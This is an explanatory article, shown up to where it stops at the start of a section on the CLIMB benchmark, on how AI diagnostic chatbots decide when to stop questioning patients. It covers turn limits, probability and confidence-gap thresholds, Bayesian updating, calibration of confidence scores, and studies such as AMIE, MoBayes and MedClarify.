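# Stopping rules in AI diagnostic dialogue: turn limits, probability thresholds and confidence gaps

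## How a diagnostic dialogue works and where it can end

A diagnostic dialogue is a conversation in which a clinician, or a computer program doing part of a clinician's job, questions a patient to find out what is wrong. Physicians call this questioning history-taking. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a belief that in some settings the history alone yields 60–80% of diagnoses. The paper introduced AMIE, a Google chatbot for diagnostic dialogue.

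Patients seldom volunteer everything that matters. Someone who types "my chest hurts" usually has to be asked for the details that distinguish heartburn from a heart attack. After each answer, a diagnostic program uses a *stopping rule* to decide whether to ask another question or end the questioning. Many systems base this rule on how many questions the patient has answered, the estimated probability of the leading diagnosis, and how far that probability exceeds the runner-up's.

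The idea is much older than today's chatbots. Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, described a program that weighed the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of another test and the value of what it might show. Borst, in a commentary on that program, compared it to a physician who assesses the case, picks a test and reassesses, repeating this until making the diagnosis. Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens (1972), in *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis*, applied probabilities to the questioning of patients. They objected that in the usual alternative, a branching questionnaire, one untypical answer can steer the program away from questions that are vital to recognising the problem. A program that tracks probabilities can usually recover, because an untypical answer makes a diagnosis less likely without ruling it out.

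### The loop

*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the whole diagnostic cycle as an algorithm, which makes its system a convenient example. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, handles only the wording, while a separate statistical module makes the diagnosis.

The module starts from a table that gives each disease's starting probability and how often patients with that disease report each symptom. For one dataset, the table covers 49 diseases and 314 features. The patient describes the complaint in free text, the LLM extracts the findings, and the module updates the probabilities. The result is a *differential*, a ranked list of diagnoses that could explain the patient's condition, here with a probability for each. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) shows one from the middle of a conversation. The patient has had a cough for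 about three weeks and has recently coughed up blood. The system gives tuberculosis 89%, bronchitis 5% and pneumonia 5%, then asks about chills or fever.

MoBayes asks the question with the largest *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should, on average, reduce the entropy of the differential. Entropy measures, in bits, how evenly the probability is spread across the diagnoses. It is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability and 2 when four diagnoses share it equally. To calculate the gain for a question, the module works out the differential that would follow each possible answer, averages the entropies of those differentials weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts that average from the current entropy.

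The LLM phrases the question, the patient replies, and the LLM converts the reply into a value with a confidence label. A plain "yes" counts in full, and "I think so" counts half. If the reply contains no usable value, the system asks again. Otherwise, the module updates the probabilities and applies the stopping rule. One question and its answer make up a *turn*. If the rule does not end the questioning, the next turn begins.

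Many systems use a looser version of this. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinic trial in which AMIE questioned 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments. AMIE kept a running patient summary, a working differential and a list of information gaps. It moved through five phases: intake, history-taking, checking and separating the candidate diagnoses, delivering the assessment, and a wrap-up that lasted until the patient chose to leave. Systems that compute explicit probabilities don't have to base the stopping decision on them alone. Saley and colleagues compute a full set at every turn but leave the decision to an LLM, which reasons over the probabilities and the conversation together.

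### Bayes' rule, with an invented patient

The updating step uses Bayes' rule. For a diagnosis d and an answer e,

P(d | e) = P(e | d) × P(d) / Σ P(e | d′) × P(d′)

P(d), the prior, is the probability of diagnosis d before the patient answers. P(e | d), the likelihood, is the probability that a patient with d would give answer e. The sum in the denominator runs over every diagnosis d′ on the list and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The result for each diagnosis, called the posterior, becomes its prior for the next turn.

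Using the rule this way relies on simplifying assumptions. The true diagnosis must be on the list, and the patient must have only one disease. Saley and colleagues adopt the single-disease approximation because it keeps the computation fast enough for live conversation. Multiplying in one answer after another also assumes that the answers are independent of each other once the disease is known, as MoBayes does.

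In an example with invented numbers, a patient has chest pain and the system considers four causes: acid reflux, muscle strain, acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, which includes heart attacks) and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung). The system asks whether the patient feels burning after meals, and the patient says yes. The system then multiplies each cause's current probability by the probability that a patient with that cause would say yes. This gives 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.400 for reflux, 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.030 for muscle strain, 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.030 for acute coronary syndrome and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for pulmonary embolism. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.465, gives the new differential. The system next asks whether the pain is worse lying down. The patient says yes again, and the system repeats the calculation, starting from the new probabilities.

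| | Reflux | Muscle strain | Acute coronary syndrome | Pulmonary embolism | Top-1 probability | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance of "yes" to "Burning after meals?" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| After the first "yes" | 0.860 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.860 | 0.796 |
| Chance of "yes" to "Worse lying down?" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
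| After the second "yes" | 0.944 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.944 | 0.914 |

The *top-1 probability* is the probability of the leading diagnosis, and the *confidence gap* is that probability minus the probability of the second-ranked diagnosis (the gaps in the table come from unrounded numbers). Reflux starts 3.3 times as probable as acute coronary syndrome. The first answer multiplies these odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the second by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, which brings them to about 47.

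If the answer to the first question had been "no", muscle strain would have been the most likely diagnosis, with a probability of 0.505, followed by acute coronary syndrome at 0.224. Entropy would have risen slightly, from 1.65 to 1.73 bits. The question is still worth asking because its expected gain over both answers is about 0.36 bits, but a question that helps on average can leave the system less certain after a particular answer.

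A hedged answer changes the probabilities less. If the patient had answered "I think so", MoBayes would have replaced each likelihood L with 0.5 × L + 0.5, which moves it closer to 1, the value that has no effect. The probability of reflux would then have reached only 0.614.

### The three criteria

Write p₁(t) and p₂(t) for the probabilities of the first- and second-ranked diagnoses after turn t. The three criteria are then:

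- the *turn limit*, which ends the questioning when t reaches T_max, the largest number of turns allowed;
- the probability threshold, which ends it when p₁(t) ≥ τ;
- the gap threshold, which ends it when p₁(t) − p₂(t) ≥ δ.

The designer sets T_max, τ and δ in advance. A system can use one or more of these criteria, and *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) uses all three. For the invented patient, a probability threshold of τ = 0.90 would end the dialogue after the second answer, while τ = 0.95 would let it continue. A gap threshold of δ = 0.75 would end it after the first answer.

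MoBayes adds a *warm-up*, a minimum number of turns T_min before the system may commit, because the early probabilities still mostly reflect the starting figures and the opening complaint. Other designs use different stopping criteria. *MedKGI* (2025) describes a test for stagnation. When the set of candidate diagnoses has stayed the same for a fixed number of turns, the system looks for a symptom that could refute its current hypothesis and gives a final diagnosis if it finds none. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has the LLM playing the doctor give its diagnosis once it judges the evidence sufficient, without a threshold that an outsider could adjust.

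### Four ways to end

Most people picture the dialogue ending in a commitment, where the system gives its leading diagnosis, usually with the rest of the ranked list, and asks no more questions.

The dialogue can also end in *abstention*, where the system reports that it has not reached a diagnosis and usually hands the patient over to a clinician. MoBayes abstains if no disease has reached τ by the turn limit. Kesmen and colleagues treat τ as a setting that the people who deploy the system can adjust. Raising it means fewer patients get a diagnosis, but it limits diagnoses to the cases where the system is most confident.

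A third possibility is to send the patient to emergency care, which a system can do while the diagnosis is still open. A Brazilian app called Einstein Conecta does this without using probabilities. *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the app's decision tree, which has 17 starting points for common complaints. Every path leads either to advice to go to an emergency department or to a queue for a remote consultation. Of 194,976 completed question sequences, 58.74% ended in the emergency advice. The designers had deliberately made the tree sensitive to warning signs, which helps explain the high share. These sequences came from 62,006 users, most of whom started another after the app had given them a result. Users whose first result was the emergency department were more likely to do so.

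Simulated consultations can also end this way. In *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 996 test cases, the AI doctor can recommend in-person care. The AMIE clinic trial provides little evidence about this ending because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care.

Finally, the dialogue can run out of turns, and systems handle this differently. *MedKGI* and the *Active Evidence-Seeking* protocol force a final diagnosis at the limit, which the latter sets at 10 turns. MoBayes abstains unless its leading diagnosis has crossed the threshold. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) cuts off any dialogue that goes past 50 turns and counts it as a failure, because 91% of its patient profiles contain fewer than 50 distinct pieces of information. Running out of turns can therefore be recorded as a guess that may be right, an abstention or a failure, which by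 itself makes accuracy figures hard to compare between systems with different policies at the limit.

### Too early and too late

*Premature stopping* means committing to a diagnosis before the evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives. Physicians have long called this premature closure. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) extends the term to language models and defines it broadly as giving an answer or clinical guidance when clarification, abstention, escalation or refusal would be safer. This definition covers a single reply to a single question. A definition for dialogue also needs to specify the point before which stopping is premature.

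*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines when a model has enough evidence to answer. The model sees a case one observation at a time, and after each observation it either waits or makes a final choice among ten candidate diagnoses. The *sufficiency boundary*, t*, is the first turn at which the accumulated evidence is compatible with the correct diagnosis and none of the other nine. Answering before t* is premature stopping, and waiting at t* or later is delay. A lucky guess before t* is therefore a timing error even though the diagnosis is right, while a wrong answer after t* is only a diagnostic error.

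Under this definition, the boundary depends on what the evidence can support. The definition doesn't include the top-1 probability or the confidence gap, which measure how the system has distributed its belief across possible diagnoses. Any stopping rule that relies on these numbers therefore assumes that the system's belief tracks what the evidence can support.

*Late stopping* means continuing to ask questions, or never committing to a diagnosis, after the evidence is sufficient or the patient needs action. Feng and colleagues' definition does not include the patient's need for action. Their cases are finished reports in which waiting does not harm the patient, but a real person with chest pain may need an ambulance before questioning has identified the cause.

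Some cases never contain enough information for a diagnosis. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), two psychiatrists read 1,048 hospital notes, each split into up to five sections, and marked the first section at which they could support a diagnosis. Both found enough information in 81% of the notes and too little in 9%, and a senior colleague settled the other 10%, on which they disagreed. When the whole note has too little information, the model should abstain at the last section. Abstaining earlier also counts as an error, because the model could have asked for more information.

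It is unclear how precisely anyone can locate the boundary. When both psychiatrists thought a note sufficient, they chose the same section 94.1% of the time, which is reassuring, but with at most five sections they had little room to differ. Feng and colleagues use a finer scale, with about 26 observations per case. They had three LLMs mark the boundary and kept only the cases where all three picked the same turn, so their benchmark probably excludes cases where sufficiency arrives gradually.

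## Where the confidence score comes from and whether it can be trusted

Probability thresholds and gap thresholds both need a probability for each diagnosis, but an LLM does not naturally supply one. It writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Designers can ask the LLM to state a probability, read the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer, sample many answers and count how often they agree, or calculate the probability separately with Bayes' rule. A stopping rule treats a 0.95 the same way whichever method produced it, although its meaning can differ considerably between methods.

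### Measuring calibration

A threshold of 0.95 limits errors to about one in twenty only if diagnoses that score 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. Statisticians call this agreement between score and frequency *calibration*. The usual measure of how far a system falls short of it is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, write as

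ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

To calculate it, sort n diagnoses into bins by score. For each bin Bₘ, take the difference between the share of correct diagnoses (acc) and the average score (conf), ignoring the sign. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of diagnoses in each bin. Here is an invented set of 100 diagnoses:

| Score | Diagnoses | Average score | Share correct | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
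|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Below 0.7 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.125, but a stopping rule with τ = 0.9 ends the dialogue only for cases in the first row, where the calibration error is 0.15 and one diagnosis in five is wrong. The overall figure can be lower than the error in the range of scores where the system stops and gives a diagnosis.

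A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the score separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case of a model whose confidence score always equals its overall accuracy. Its ECE is zero, yet its right and wrong answers get identical scores. Researchers usually measure separation with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

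### A number the model states

The simplest method is to give the LLM the conversation so far and ask for diagnoses with a confidence for each. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this after every turn. The LLM lists three candidates, each with a short rationale and a confidence, and the questioning ends when any candidate's confidence reaches 95% or after 20 turns. The rule uses the LLM's stated confidence without adjusting it, although the team chose the 95% threshold using 300 cases set aside to test it.

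The meaning of a confidence score depends partly on the prompt. In MedClarify, Wong and colleagues tell the LLM to give 0.9 to 1.0 to a disease it expects to be correct, 0.6 to 0.9 to a possible one and less than 0.6 to an unlikely one. These scores are grades of plausibility rather than probabilities, since three "possible" diseases could each get 0.7, while the probabilities of competing diagnoses cannot total more than 1.

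Models tend to state high confidence whether or not their answers are right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025), nine models answered 2,522 US medical licensing questions and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. Typical scores ranged from 90 to 100, depending on the model. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-3.5, 95% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones passed even the best cut-off, 98.

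Newer models are better calibrated, at least on exams. Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Gemini ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The average ECE across the models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues used a two-step prompt that first gets an answer and then asks the LLM to rate it. The prompt came from a 2025 study by Savage and colleagues in the medical informatics journal *JAMIA*, which had also found models overconfident.

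Diagnosing real patients is harder than answering exam questions, which supply all the information at once and include the right answer among the options. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two older open models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The stated percentages had an average AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. Adding the patient's sex to the description cut Llama 3 70B's ECE for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01. No fixed threshold can work with a score that shifts this much over one detail.

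Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, are more favourable to stated confidence. They revealed cases to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 in six steps, from 1% of the information to all of it, and compared 27 ways of scoring confidence. With GPT-4.1, plain stated confidence had a correlation of at least 0.98 with accuracy on all three datasets. But a correlation across six steps shows only that average confidence and average accuracy rose together. A model whose confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.95 while its accuracy rose from 20% to 60% could score just as well. Like Bentegeac and colleagues, who used the same licensing-exam dataset, Ren and colleagues found that stated confidence on that dataset was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

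### The probability of the answer text

An LLM computes a probability for every token it could write next. When the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence score. Bentegeac and colleagues found that this probability predicted whether an answer was right better than the model's stated confidence did, for all nine models, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87. When GPT-4o's letter probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. The method only works if the provider discloses these probabilities, which ruled out Claude and Gemini at the time.

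In a dialogue, the answer is usually a phrase of several tokens. Ren and colleagues describe a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The first, "Ant", had a very low probability, but the tokens that followed it had high ones, so the average was 0.754. Multiplying the probabilities would better reflect the low first value, but it also gives long names lower scores. If the first token had a probability of 0.2 and the other four 0.95 each, the average would be 0.80 and the product 0.16.

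Confidence scores taken from short answers can also be uninformative. Gao and colleagues also asked their models a yes-or-no question about each disease and compared the probabilities of the two options. Every score fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and the AUROC was about 0.50. The ECE for sepsis was still only 0.07, apparently because a constant score of about 0.33 is not far from the 43% of patients who had sepsis. For heart failure, which 11% of patients had, the ECE was 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other.

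Asking the LLM a different question can produce a better confidence score. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on games in which successive hints identify an object or a city. In one method, they asked the LLM whether its current guess was true and used the probability of "true" as the score. In another, they asked whether the hints were sufficient to make that guess the only correct answer. The sufficiency question is closer to what a stopping rule needs, because a lucky guess should score low. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 80 percentage points across the stages of the dialogue with the first question and 5 with the second. For Qwen2.5 72B in the object game, however, the first question did slightly better, with a difference of 42 points against 46.

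Zhang and colleagues also replaced a hint with an empty exchange, such as asking whether the hint was valid and answering yes. In the city game, Qwen2.5 72B's confidence that its guess was true rose from 52% to 67%. A stopping rule that used this score might end a dialogue just because it had gone on longer. Llama 3.1 70B's sufficiency score instead fell from 14% to 3%.

Well-calibrated confidence at every turn matters more in diagnostic dialogue than in an exam. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes ECE@T to measure it. Even good average calibration at each turn may not be enough, because the rule stops the dialogue at the first score above the threshold. If scores fluctuate from turn to turn, it will tend to stop on one that is temporarily too high.

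### Agreement across repeated samples

The system can get a confidence score by sending the LLM the same prompt many times, with some randomness in how it answers, and counting how often each diagnosis appears. If 17 of 20 samples give pneumonia, the score is 0.85. This works even when the provider hides token probabilities, but 20 samples a turn add up to 200 in a ten-turn dialogue. The system also has to count "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same answer.

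The weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but the model is so biased towards common conditions that it outputs flu almost every time, so the score is high. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that several leading models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident by this method, and that smaller models were worse.

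In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agreement was usually the best-calibrated score on quiz questions, which have one correct answer from the start. In the city game, where many answers fit the early hints, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement score showed almost no tendency to rise as hints accumulated. A patient's opening complaint is more like the city game, because many diagnoses can fit it.

### A separate Bayesian calculation

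A posterior is only as reliable as the prior and likelihoods used to calculate it. Kesmen and colleagues keep these in a table outside the LLM, but other systems get them from the LLM. *BALAR* (2026) works through a case that ends in a diagnosis of migraine. The LLM labels a vascular cause "neutral" and a non-vascular one "likely", and the system converts these labels to prior probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. The LLM also estimates that the patient has a 0.72 chance of answering the first question with a definite yes if the cause is vascular, and a 0.08 chance if it is not. After the patient replies, the probability of a vascular cause with episodic symptoms rises from 19% to 59%. The calculation is sound, but Bayes' rule doesn't test the LLM judgements used as its inputs.

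The calculation can also count the same evidence twice. In the earlier chest-pain example, a yes to "Burning after meals?" raised the probability of reflux from 0.50 to 0.860. If the system then asks the same question in other words, gets another yes and treats the two answers as independent, the probability rises to 0.971, even though the patient has given no new information. Real questions seldom overlap completely, but many symptoms occur together, and treating them as independent raises the leading probability too fast.

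The confidence score can also be wrong if the system treats symptoms it hasn't asked about as absent. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), a study of faults in networks, analyses a Bayesian calculation that treats every unreported finding this way. The calculation penalises the true cause for effects that occurred but that nobody observed. The bias disappears if the calculation allows for an unreported finding to be either present or absent. Early in a medical dialogue, the patient has not yet mentioned most symptoms, so the same mistake would count heavily against the correct diagnosis.

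### MedClarify and temperature scaling

At each turn, MedClarify has the LLM list five diagnoses with scores, then adjusts the scores with Bayes' rule so that earlier answers keep their influence. Wong and colleagues argue that an LLM that scores the case afresh each turn tends to fixate on the same few details. A diagnosis new to the list starts with the average probability of the existing ones. The questioning ends when the probability of the top diagnosis exceeds 0.97, when the confidence gap exceeds 0.85, or after ten turns.

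Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases with simulated patients, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. MedClarify had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16, compared with 0.37 for a plain system that also asked follow-up questions. Bayesian updating may not explain all of this large improvement, because MedClarify also chose its questions differently, using a version of expected information gain. An ECE of 0.16 is still large for a system with a threshold of 0.97. If diagnoses at that threshold were overconfident by 0.16, about one in five would be wrong.

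After each Bayesian update, MedClarify applies *temperature scaling*, a standard way of softening overconfident probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the unnormalised log-probability of diagnosis i, and T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one moves them closer together. MedClarify uses 1.1. If two diagnoses have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, scaling raises the odds of 32.3 to 1 to the power 1/1.1. This gives odds of 23.6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.959 for the leading diagnosis. It would need a probability of about 0.979 before scaling to pass the 0.97 threshold afterwards, so a system that used this threshold alone would often ask more questions.

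Wong and colleagues use temperature scaling partly to delay stopping. More commonly, designers fit the temperature, T, to cases with known diagnoses so that the scaled probabilities match the system's accuracy. Even a mild temperature, such as T = 1.1, can have a strong effect when the system applies it at every turn. If each scaled result becomes the next turn's prior, the first answer in a ten-turn dialogue is scaled ten times and keeps only 1/1.1¹⁰, or 39%, of its original weight in the log-odds.

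### Why a good ranking isn't enough

Wong and colleagues argue that the LLM's scores only need to rank the candidate diagnoses sensibly and don't have to be calibrated. That is reasonable for producing a final list when the turns run out, but much less convincing for a stopping rule, which compares a score with a fixed number.

If a system's leading diagnosis always scores 0.60 when it is right and 0.40 when it is wrong, the scores rank right above wrong perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But no score would reach a threshold of 0.90, so every dialogue would run to the turn limit. If the two scores were 0.99 and 0.96 instead, the AUROC would still be 1, but every dialogue would end after the first turn. Temperature scaling can change the spread of the probabilities within a differential but not their order, so it can't correct a wrong leading diagnosis.

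A designer can use a good ranking by choosing the threshold on cases with known diagnoses, as Sanghvi and colleagues did. That threshold may not work for another model. In the exam study by Bentegeac and colleagues, the best cut-off for stated confidence was 85 for both Llama models and 98 for GPT-4, so a hospital's stopping rule could fail if it switched to a new LLM and kept the old threshold. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) instead calibrates the estimated clinical loss from committing to a diagnosis and uses that estimate to guide stopping.

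### When the true disease is not on the list

Normalising the scores so that they sum to 1 divides all the probability among the listed diseases, even when the patient has something else. This rests on what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption, which is that the model's predefined set contains every class that exists.

Suppose the chest-pain patient, with reflux at 0.944 after two answers, actually has shingles, which is not among the four causes. The system asks about a rash over the painful area, and the patient says yes. If that answer has a 1% chance under each of the four listed causes, all four products shrink by the same factor, and normalising restores the old probabilities exactly. Reflux stays at 0.944, and the final probabilities don't show that the answer was very unlikely under every diagnosis on the list.

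One remedy is to add an entry for "something else" to the list of diagnoses. If that entry has a 2% probability before this turn, and patients in that group have a 20% chance of such a rash, the patient's yes raises it to 29% and lowers reflux to about 67%. The 20% is hard to justify because it has to cover every disease the designer left out, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that the set of unknown classes is unbounded. MedClarify instead allows new diagnoses to be added to the list, and one of its candidate questions at each turn is meant to uncover them.

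This helps only if the LLM's list of diagnoses includes the right disease. In a test on rare-disease cases, *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) found the right disease on 33.4% of the lists from MedGemma-27B, a medical LLM, and on 30.0% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. On the remaining lists, any confidence gap would have been between two wrong diagnoses.

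## Turn limits and what further questions add

A turn limit doesn't depend on confidence scores, so it still ends the dialogue when the scores are wrong or the true disease is missing from the list of candidates. But it doesn't guarantee that the answers are informative, since a vague reply uses up a turn just as a decisive one does.

Tests also differ in what they count towards the limit. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a test of diagnostic interviews, allows 20 questions but counts each message from the system as one question, even if it asks several things. *KlinikeBench* (2026) sets a limit of ten patient turns and a separate limit on steps, which include the system's use of tools. Two systems with the same limit may therefore collect very different amounts of information.

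### Three policies at the limit

The reported result can change considerably depending on whether a case that reaches the turn limit ends in a guess, an abstention or a recorded failure. Suppose a system questions 100 patients. It gives a diagnosis before the limit for 70 of them, and 56 of those diagnoses are right. For the other 30, who reach the limit, its leading diagnosis is right 9 times.

| Policy at the limit | Patients given a diagnosis | Correct | Reported result |
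|---|---|---|---|
| Forced diagnosis | 100 | 65 | 65% accuracy |
| Abstention | 70 | 56 | 80% selective accuracy, 70% coverage |
| Counted as failure | 70 | 56 | 56% accuracy |

*Coverage* is the share of patients for whom the system commits to a diagnosis, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those diagnoses that are correct. Forcing a diagnosis for the 30 undiagnosed patients here adds 9 correct answers and 21 wrong ones. Abstention, which MoBayes uses, avoids the 21 errors but leaves all 30 patients for a clinician. Counting these patients as failures makes sense only in a benchmark, because a real patient who reaches the limit still needs a diagnosis or a handover.

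When a turn limit forces an answer, a ranked list is more likely to include the correct diagnosis than a single answer is. In the AMIE clinic trial, Brodeur and colleagues found that the first diagnosis on the list matched the final diagnosis for 56% of 98 patients. The top three included it for 75% and the top seven for 90%. Those conversations ran until the patient chose to leave, so a list from a conversation cut short by a limit would probably be less accurate. Recording which answers were forced also helps. CLIMB's software flags every case in which it had to request the final diagnosis, so readers can separate those from the diagnoses a model gave unprompted.

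### The fewest questions that could be enough

Suppose a patient has one of K equally likely diseases and answers every yes-or-no question correctly. After n answers, there are at most 2ⁿ patterns of yes and no. Each disease needs a pattern of its own, so 2ⁿ must be at least K, and n must be at least log₂ K.

DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients that CLIMB draws on, covers 49 diseases. Five yes-or-no answers give only 32 patterns and six give 64, so the system must be able to ask six questions to tell all the diseases apart (log₂ 49 is 5.61). With ideal questions, it could identify 15 of the diseases after five questions and the other 34 after six, an average of 5.69 questions per disease.

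Accepting a probability of 0.95 instead of certainty barely lowers this minimum. If the other 48 diseases share the remaining 0.05 equally, the differential still has 0.57 bits of entropy, the most possible when one disease has a probability of 0.95. The system must therefore remove just over 5 bits, and a yes-or-no question removes at most one bit on average.

Real questions usually remove much less than one bit of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question removes a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the chance of a yes is one in ten, even a perfectly reliable answer removes only 0.47 bits on average. Diseases also don't produce their symptoms every time. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of patients with the diseases in one half of the list and 20% of patients with those in the other half. The answer then removes at most 0.28 bits on average, and the system would need more than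 20 such answers, each about a different symptom, to remove 5.61 bits. Hedged replies, "don't know" answers and symptoms that tend to occur together raise the number of questions needed.

The number of questions needed falls because some diseases are much more common than others and the opening complaint already makes many unlikely. Open questions can also provide more than one bit of information. *Think Like a Doctor* criticises test designs that let patients answer only yes, no or unknown, because the system then has to ask separately about upper, lower, left and right to locate a pain. Asking "Where does it hurt?" could locate it in one turn.

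### How designers choose the number

The 50-turn limit in *Think Like a Doctor* exceeds the number of facts in most of its patient profiles, so it serves as a safeguard against endless dialogues. Annotators checked 45 dialogues for invented answers. These contained 265 patient turns, about six each, so few can have come near the limit.

The limit of ten in MedClarify and *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* is much tighter. If each answer removed 0.28 bits of uncertainty, ten answers would narrow 49 equally likely diseases to the equivalent of seven. Models in the second study can narrow the list further because they can also request examination findings and test results, which are often more informative than symptoms.

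Even so, the 15 models it tested were on average 12.75 percentage points less accurate than when they read the complete case at once. Many answers went from correct to wrong rather than to partly correct, so the models were not answering more cautiously when they had less evidence. The paper links the drop to premature closure and inefficient questioning, but its comparison doesn't separate these from the effect of the turn limit, since a model that asks poor questions will also run out of turns sooner.

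### Do longer conversations give better diagnoses?

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper that introduced AMIE, describes a test on transcripts of finished consultations with patient actors. The researchers cut each transcript down to its first few turns and asked AMIE for a differential diagnosis. The share of differentials with the right diagnosis in the top three began to level off within 10 turns, whether AMIE or a primary care physician had conducted the interview.

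Part of the reason may be that the later turns contained few questions. In one consultation that the paper prints in full, a 45-year-old with chest pain answers three messages of questions. AMIE then gives its assessment, urges the patient to seek immediate care and says goodbye. Closing messages like these can't improve a diagnosis, so the curve shows when AMIE had heard enough to reach its usual accuracy, but not what ten more well-chosen questions would have added.

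*MedRoundsQA* (2026) found a similar plateau when it turned exam cases into consultations for 15 LLMs. Accuracy levelled off after about 6 to 12 turns, although the models went on to ask more relevant questions. In matched simulations, resident physicians were nearly twice as accurate as the models and took fewer turns. Better diagnoses were therefore possible from the same patients, and the models either failed to ask for the decisive findings or failed to use them.

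In *Hx2Dx* (2026), which allows up to 50 turns, the length of the consultation didn't predict which models did well. GPT Luna 6 and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by almost 20 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout both finished after about 20 to 25 turns, and their accuracy differed by a similar amount. For most models, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than the others. Difficult cases take longer and also go wrong more often, so this doesn't show that the extra turns did harm.

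A fairer test changes the limit and keeps the cases the same. *KlinikeBench* did this for its limit on steps:

| Success rate | 32 steps | 45 steps | 60 steps | No step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 34% | 32% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 36% | 40% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 26% | 22% | 26% |

All three models did better without a step limit than with a limit of 32 steps, by 4 to 8 percentage points, but the gains in between were uneven. The patient could still take only ten turns, so these figures reflect the benefit of more steps for the whole task, including tool use. They are weak evidence on whether questioning patients for longer helps.

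### Forcing models to keep asking

CLIMB directly tests what extra questions add. Kesmen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind MoBayes, created simulated patients with one to four conditions at once. They built 800 cases from DDXPlus and another 800 from ePOCT+, a decision tool for treating sick children. Each patient also had one or two complaints unrelated to any of the conditions.

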